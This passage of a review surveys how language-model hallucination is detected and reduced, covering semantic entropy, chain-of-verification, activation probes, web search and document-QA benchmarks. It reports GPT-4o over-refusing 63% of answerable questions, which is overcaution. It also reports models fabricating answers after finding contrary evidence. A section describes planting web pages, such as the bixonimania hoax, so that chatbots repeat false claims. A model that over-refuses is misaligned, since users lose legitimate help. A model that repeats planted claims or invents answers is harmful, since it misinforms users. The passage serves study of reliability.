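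Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions. Its average AUC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. They claim only that the method detects what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next, and say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

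### Checking a draft with new questions

Chain-of-verification uses the model's further answers to correct a reply as well as to judge it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had one model carry out four steps:

1. Write a draft answer.
2. List questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. Answer those questions.
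4. Rewrite the draft to fit the answers.

In one test, Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, such as politicians born in Boston. The share of correct names rose from 17% in its ordinary answers to 36% with the best version of the method. The model dropped about three-quarters of the wrong names but also about a third of the correct ones. It answered roughly 70% of the individual checking questions correctly, so it evidently had information that it did not use when writing the lists.

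Checking a draft with follow-up questions is less promising when the whole subject is invented. A draft about a nonexistent painter would prompt questions such as "Where did she study?", which also assume that she existed. If the new answer conflicts with the draft, the model may remove the school but keep the painter. Also asking whether she existed might help, but that is a direct query. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also warns that checks without outside data can confirm wrong answers.

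That 2026 paper gives engineering as an example of a field where a model's own knowledge may be too limited or out of date for the job.

### A fresh conversation or the same one

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, possibly in the same conversation that had produced it. Asking in a new conversation would probably have worked better, though the evidence for this comes from other kinds of error.

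Dhuliawala and colleagues had a model check its own drafts, either with the draft in view or in separate prompts that hid it. On a harder list task, 15% of the names were correct with the draft in view and 22% with separate prompts. For biographies, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% without checking to 60.8% with the draft in view and 63.7% with separate prompts. Adding a step that explicitly compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%, a larger gain than hiding the draft had produced.

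*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested ways to restore a model's normal behavior after a user had pressed false claims on it. Deleting the earlier conversation worked in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Asking the model to check its answer in the same conversation worked in only 3, and a message from the user withdrawing the false claim worked in only 2. The false claims in this study came from the user, and a model may treat its own inventions differently.

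*ExAnte* (2025), which tests whether models can avoid using knowledge from after a given date, also favors independent checks, but its figures don't consistently support them. It describes GPT-4o's error rate as falling when the check is done in a separate conversation instead of the same one, but the reported rate rises from 3.41% to 4.12%.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little sign that models defend what they have written. When offered correct fixes to their own drafts, four models accepted them about as readily as a model that had not written the draft. The difference of 5.1 percentage points could be due to chance. The task was following instructions rather than recalling facts, but the result suggests that a fresh conversation helps mainly because it contains no false text to copy.

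The wording of the new question also matters. Dhuliawala and colleagues got better results from open checking questions than from yes-or-no questions that included the claim, because models tended to answer yes. Jung and Gonen found that models reject invented terms more often when asked whether they exist, even though that is also a yes-or-no question. Both findings can hold, because a question such as "Was she born in 1871?" supplies a detail to agree with and assumes that she existed. For a doubtful name, it makes sense to ask whether the thing exists and, separately, to ask several times for a detail that the name does not reveal. Agrawal and colleagues got their best results from a similar combination.

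### When invented answers agree

Resampling can miss an invented detail when a name suggests the answer. "Methods in Intelligent Human", one of Jung and Gonen's invented conferences, suggests artificial intelligence, so a model could easily give that subject in ten runs out of ten. The entropy would be close to zero, although every description would be invented. Asking what year the conference began would be a better test, because the name gives no clue to the date.

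Agrawal and colleagues found the same problem with authors. GPT-4 had invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked who wrote it, GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman in all three sessions. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. An indirect query therefore works least well for titles that closely resemble real ones, which are also the titles most likely to fool a reader. Asking for the year or place of publication could help, but a real paper may have appeared in different years as a preprint, at a conference and in a journal.

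Consistent errors also occur outside references. Spracklen and colleagues found that models often repeat the same nonexistent package names, so resampling would miss many of them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that wrong answers that recur in every sample are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. All four kinds of detector it tested had clear difficulty with these answers. If larger models make fewer errors that vary between samples, consistent errors could make up a growing share of the total.

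The opposite error occurs with obscure real things. A model may recognize the title of a real paper but fail to recall its authors, and then name different people each time it is asked. This inconsistency is a false alarm if the check is meant to detect whether the paper exists, but not if it is meant to detect whether the named authors can be trusted.

### Detectors that read activations

A detector with access to a model's activations does not need repeated answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. These probes target invented names, dates and citations in the reply, whereas the entity latents discussed earlier respond to a name in the question.

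To get training data, researchers asked models for long, detailed answers about subjects such as famous people, landmark court cases and scientific topics. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the answers and labeled it as supported or not. The simplest detector trained on these labels is a linear probe on a late layer of the model. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

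The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The detection rate is the share of invented entities, or of wrong answers to the short questions, that each method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones.

| Method | Long answers: AUC | Detection rate (%) | Short answers: AUC | Detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30 | 0.84 | 55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39 | 0.81 | 55 |
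| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65 | 0.95 | 86 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72 | 0.98 | 95 |

Token entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each next token and needs only one run. It did about as well as semantic entropy on short answers here, unlike in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. The comparison with the probes is less fair, because the probes were trained on thousands of labeled examples and the entropy methods used none.

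The labels also limit what the probes can learn. A human annotator agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labeling process caught 81% of the errors but also marked 16% of the unchanged entities as invented. They counted an entity as invented if the search found too little information to decide. This probably mislabeled some obscure real people and papers, so a probe trained on these labels may learn to flag obscure entities.

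A probe attached to one model detected invented details in other models' text almost as well as in that model's own. This makes the probe useful for monitoring, but it also suggests that the probe responds largely to the reading model's estimate of how plausible a passage is, rather than to the writing model's own uncertainty.

Kazei's results show why a detector's high score should be compared with what the question alone can predict. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe that predicted whether an answer would be correct was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than a classifier that saw only the question and its category. In Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of questions. When Kazei applied the probes to a different set, about four-fifths of the advantage remained for Llama, but most of it disappeared for Qwen and Gemma 2 2B. A detector that works for one model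 and subject may therefore fail for another.

### Cost, access and false alarms

Resampling methods differ most in how much extra text the model has to produce.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Direct query | Replies only | 10 short answers per title |
| Indirect query | Replies only | 3 lists of authors, plus comparisons |
| SelfCheckGPT with yes-or-no questions | Replies only | 20 passages and about 160 checks for an eight-sentence passage |
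| Semantic entropy | Replies, and token probabilities for the full version | 10 answers, plus comparisons |
| Chain-of-verification | Replies only | A plan, an answer to each checking question and a new draft |
| Activation probe | Activations | Very little once trained |

Agrawal and colleagues called their methods impractically expensive. Running all their queries on GPT-4's 1,000 titles cost about $74 at May 2023 prices, or 7 cents a title. But a few samples may be enough. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) puts the minimum for consistency methods at five runs, though Agrawal and colleagues used three lists of authors. When Manakul and colleagues cut SelfCheckGPT's samples from 20 to four, its correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

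Limited access to a model can rule out a detection method, even one that takes little compute. Users of a commercial chatbot see only its replies, so they cannot run an activation probe on it. The full version of semantic entropy, which *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes in its benchmark of detectors, needs the probability of each sampled reply. Farquhar and colleagues could not get these probabilities from GPT-4 when they tested it, so they used the version that only counts answers.

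False alarms are a problem even for the best probe. Suppose a long answer names 100 things, of which ten are invented. At the setting in the results table, the probe with LoRA adapters would flag about seven of the invented things and nine of the 90 real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Semantic entropy would flag about four of the invented things and also nine real ones.

Obeso and colleagues also had the software stop and abstain whenever a token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing wrong answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones.

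## What web search changes

Asking a model again can reveal uncertainty about a detail, but checking whether the thing exists usually takes evidence from outside the model. Most commercial chatbots can now search the web for it. The model, or software around it, first determines whether to search. (ChatGPT probably denied the raid on Caracas because it hadn't searched.) If it searches, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages or extracts, and the software adds this text to the prompt. The model then searches again or writes its reply, one token at a time as before.

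Web search adds text from retrieved pages to the model's input, which makes the model more likely to state the facts in that text. This is how search corrects an outdated answer. But the pages may not be about the thing the user named. The model has to detect this and stop, and nothing in the process guarantees that it will.

### What an empty result is worth

The earlier calculation for names that a model doesn't recognize also works for empty searches. Here *k* is the share of real things of a given kind that the search finds, and *e* is the probability, before the search, that the thing is real. If a search never returns a match for something nonexistent, Bayes' rule gives

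P(real, given no match) = *e*(1 − *k*)/(1 − *ek*).

The table shows the probability that the thing is real after a search finds nothing.

| Share of real things the search finds | Real with 50% probability beforehand | Real with 90% probability beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 8% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |

A published appeal decision or a package on npm belongs in the top row if the search covers the right register, while a village fair belongs in the bottom row or below it. The starting probability that a name is real matters just as much. If nine in ten of the names people ask about are real and the search misses 40% of the real ones, a name with no matches is still more likely to be real than not.

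Searching again helps only if the new search could find something the first one missed. A different spelling might work, but no search will find a person, event or source that nobody has written about online. The model's failure to recognize the name adds less evidence of nonexistence than it seems to, because much of its training text came from the same web.

### Models with search on and off

Jung and Gonen noticed that the latest chat versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web before responding, and that this often helps them decline to answer questions about made-up concepts. They think this is probably because the search finds no match. They give no rates for this informal observation, and none of their published fabrication rates come from these versions.

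Jung and Gonen also give three reasons why search doesn't solve the problem. A search for a rare real term may return a few pages, but the model may still invent details because it learned little about the term in training. In languages other than English, searches may miss more real things (a lower *k* in the formula), so models would abstain on them too often. And some organizations can't let a model search at all, for privacy, security or cost reasons. Jung and Gonen point out that these organizations are often in fields where errors matter most, such as health care and national security.

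*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a controlled comparison for a related problem. It gave ten models 889 questions that each take two to five steps to answer, with one impossible step. One question asks which country will host the 2050 edition of the sports competition that Cuba first entered in 1900. A model can work out that the competition is the Olympics, but nobody knows the host. Other questions rest on a false premise or leave out something essential, such as who "we" are.

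Each model answered every question once without search and once with up to eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A refusal counted as correct only if it identified the actual flaw. The table shows six of the models, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Correct refusals: no search | With search | Answered as if valid: no search | With search | Used all searches, gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
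| Qwen3.5 397B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6 | 26.8 | 47.4 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.8 | 24.0 | 58.7 | 39.9 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.6 | 17.0 | 64.2 | 35.1 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 68.8 | 72.7 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5 | 13.8 | 74.6 | 35.5 | 50.4 |

Search lowered the rate of correct refusals for nine of the ten models, and Xie and colleagues conclude that it makes models lose correct refusals more often than gain them. With search, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 43% of the correct refusals it had made without it, and gained correct refusals on only 7% of the other questions.

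That conclusion is less damning than it sounds, because for eight of the ten models search also reduced the share of questions they answered as if they were valid, often by a lot. Many of the lost refusals were runs that used up their eight searches and ended with no reply, whereas a commercial chatbot would presumably have to reply. With those runs excluded, GLM-5.1 refused correctly in 28% of cases with search and 25% without, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 40% without search to 35% with it. By this measure, five models improved and five got worse. The unfinished questions were probably not typical, so this isn't a fair comparison either, but it suggests that how much search reduces correct refusals depends heavily on what a system does when its searches run out.

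All ten models also ran with their reasoning modes off, and a search of an old encyclopedia is much narrower than a search of the web. However, when Xie and colleagues repeated the test of the best model with a 2019 copy of Wikipedia, none of its results changed by more than two percentage points.

With search, every model did best on questions with false premises, where correct refusal rates ranged from 17% to 59%, compared with 11% to 27% on questions with unknowable answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that a retrieved page can contradict a false premise, but nothing comparable prompts a model to stop looking for an unknowable answer.

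Invented names may be closer to the harder group. No encyclopedia states that Koponeniella brandegeei isn't a plant, so the only evidence a search can usually provide is that it found nothing. Xie and colleagues did not count repeated unsuccessful searches as enough evidence for a model to refuse. That is reasonable for their questions, most of which have some other flaw to find, but for an invented name it would rule out the best evidence available.

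### Near matches

Some search tools never return an empty result. The one in HopRefusalBench turns the query and every document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It always returns the three documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's, even if none is relevant. Web search engines differ in the details, but they also tend to return something. A model that searches for an invented name will therefore often receive pages about something similar, and may attribute facts from those pages to the invented name.

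Xie and colleagues give the example of a question about the release date of the first number-one pop hit by the English scientist who wrote the *Principia*. That scientist is Isaac Newton, who had no pop hits. GPT-5.4 found enough material early on to expose the false premise, but it continued for about 15,000 more tokens. It finally answered that the hit was "Magic" by Olivia Newton-John, released on May 23, 1980.

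In another example, the question assumes that the retired athlete Bo Jackson currently plays for a team. Kimi K2.5 rejected this premise when it could not search the web. With search, it found that Jackson was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated that role as playing for the team, and answered the rest of the question.

Xie and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate mechanisms, so they don't show how common such errors are. A related rate covers runs in which a retrieved page contained enough to show that the question was flawed. In 16% to 42% of those runs, depending on the model, the model kept searching and then answered the question anyway. Better search would not have fixed those errors, because the model already had the evidence.

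Near matches also weaken the evidence from a successful search. Suppose a name has a 50% chance of being real, and the search finds 99% of real things but also returns a convincing match for 20% of nonexistent ones. After a match, the probability that the thing is real is

0.99/(0.99 + 0.20) ≈ 83%.

One in six of the apparent successes would be about something else. Checking other details as well as the name would catch many of these errors. For example, the city alone would show that the invented Hong Kong bookstore Storyhouse is not the theatre of that name in Chester.

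### Explanations of invented sayings

In April 2025, people discovered that they could type a made-up phrase into Google, add the word "meaning", and often get an explanation. The explanations came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's language models write above the search results. The best-known phrase was "You can't lick a badger twice", which the overview explained as a warning that you can't trick the same person twice. Google said that when a search is nonsensical, its systems try to find the most relevant results in the limited material available.

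As with "levamisole dermatitis", the interpretation is reasonable, but the claim that people use the saying is fabricated. Some overviews also gave the saying an origin.

The lack of results for the exact badger phrase should have counted as strong evidence that it is not a real saying, because almost every English saying in common use has been explained in a dictionary or asked about on a forum. But a search for it can still return pages about badgers and about proverbs on being fooled twice, which provide enough material for an explanation. Asking what the phrase means also presupposes that it has a meaning, and the product is designed to write summaries. It could have shown the ordinary search results without an overview, or labeled its explanation as a guess.

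People shared these examples because they were funny, so the examples don't show how often AI Overviews explained invented phrases or how often it declined.

### Planted pages

So far, the web has contained nothing about the invented thing. Anyone can change that by publishing a page about it.

*Nature* reported in 2026 on bixonimania, a disease that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, had invented as a test. It supposedly affected the skin around the eyes and was caused by blue light from screens. In 2024 she posted material about it online, including two fake research papers, and several leading chatbots were soon describing it to users as real. Among other clues, the papers thanked a member of the Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*, and stated that they were made up. Researchers with no part in the hoax still cited one of them in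 a journal article, which the journal later retracted.

The chatbots presumably found the material by searching, since it was too new for most training data. If so, search made their answers worse. Without it, a model would not have recognized the name and might have said so. Repeating a hoax is not hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definition, but it still misinforms the user about a disease that does not exist. The statement that the papers were invented helped no more than the contrary evidence did in HopRefusalBench.

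In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little work it takes to get AI tools to repeat an invented claim. He published a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a South Dakota championship that had never taken place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not. This example is harmless, but a company could use the same method to get itself to the top of a list of the best clinics.

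Planted pages are most effective when little else has been written about the subject. A false page about diabetes competes with many thousands of sound ones, but for a while the web had little about bixonimania besides the planted pages. Whoever publishes first about an invented name therefore controls almost everything a search for it returns. A search match is good evidence that something is real only if the sources are independent and at least one of them would have checked the claim. Neither Germain's own website nor an unreviewed paper that nobody else has confirmed meets that standard.

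Both hoaxes are now poor tests because the reports that exposed them are online. A chatbot that correctly calls bixonimania a hoax today may simply have found that coverage, so its answer is little evidence of how it would handle a planted page that nobody has exposed. Testing that requires new hoaxes, which researchers could place in a closed collection of documents to avoid misleading anyone else.

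### Details missing from supplied documents

Many organizations let a model search only their own files, or put documents straight into the prompt. The model then has to detect when a question mentions something the documents don't support.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse to answer when questions and documents have been altered so that a reliable answer is no longer possible. The alterations introduce six kinds of flaw, including ambiguity, contradiction and false premises. In one false-premise example, the question is how many Model Z cars a company sold, but according to the document the company never released the Model Z, so the model should refuse to answer.

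When a question contains a smaller invented detail, Muhamed and colleagues expect the model to answer it. One question is about what a Mars rover's new lidar sensor found. The document mentions no such sensor, only that the rover found traces of water with its drill, and the expected answer is "traces of water". That seems wrong, because a user who reads it will believe that the rover has a lidar sensor that found water. A better answer would be that the rover found traces of water with its drill.

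More than 30 models were tested in mid-2025. With a single document, the best of the leading models, Claude Sonnet 4, refused for the right reason on 73% of the questions it should have refused. With several documents, which is closer to what a search returns, the best result was 47%, from DeepSeek-R1. These figures cover all six kinds of flaw. On false premises alone, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78% with several documents, so imaginary products seem easier to handle than most of the other flaws.

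The prompt gave the models more help than an ordinary user would, by listing the possible reasons for refusing and telling them to look for problems first. These instructions may also have made some models too cautious. GPT-4o refused 63% of the single-document questions that it should have answered.

In a newer study, *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint from July 2026, Eliav (2026) generated an imaginary world of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures and put parts of it into prompts of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then answered questions. Some questions were about a detail of one of these entities that the text never gave. No model invented such a detail in 5,760 answers.

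Eliav warns that this could reflect a habit of declining as well as careful checking. Habit alone is an unlikely explanation for prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, because the models also answered at least 98% of the questions whose answers were in the text. It is a real possibility for longer prompts. When questions contained a false figure, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of them at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000. The sample is also smaller than the total of 5,760 answers suggests, because they come from about 120 missing-fact questions (20 at each of six lengths), repeated across models and formats.

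The task is much easier than answering a question about an invented name on the open web. The supplied text contains everything relevant, like a full list of US presidents, and each solar system has its own entry, so it is clear when a fact is missing. "The text doesn't say" is then a correct and complete answer. The solar systems are also closer to fictional entities than to nonexistent ones, because the text establishes facts about them, and the model was never asked about a system that wasn't in the text. Web search returns only a selection of pages, so a fact missing from them may be on another page.

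Models can invent answers even when they are given documents to work from. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models on documents generated from a database. Some questions asked about entities that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others about details that a particular document left out. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model made up answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other strong models did so for 5% to 7%. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could take prompts of that length made up answers to more than 10%.

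Being good at finding facts did not prevent fabrication. Qwen3 235B got about 89% of all the questions right at 32,000 tokens, but fabricated answers to roughly 23% of those about missing things. Roig's results may differ from Eliav's zero because three of Eliav's five models were commercial, while all of Roig's were open. They may also differ because only Roig asked about absent entities. Roig's overall rates combine these questions with those about omitted details, so they can't show which kind caused more of the fabrication.
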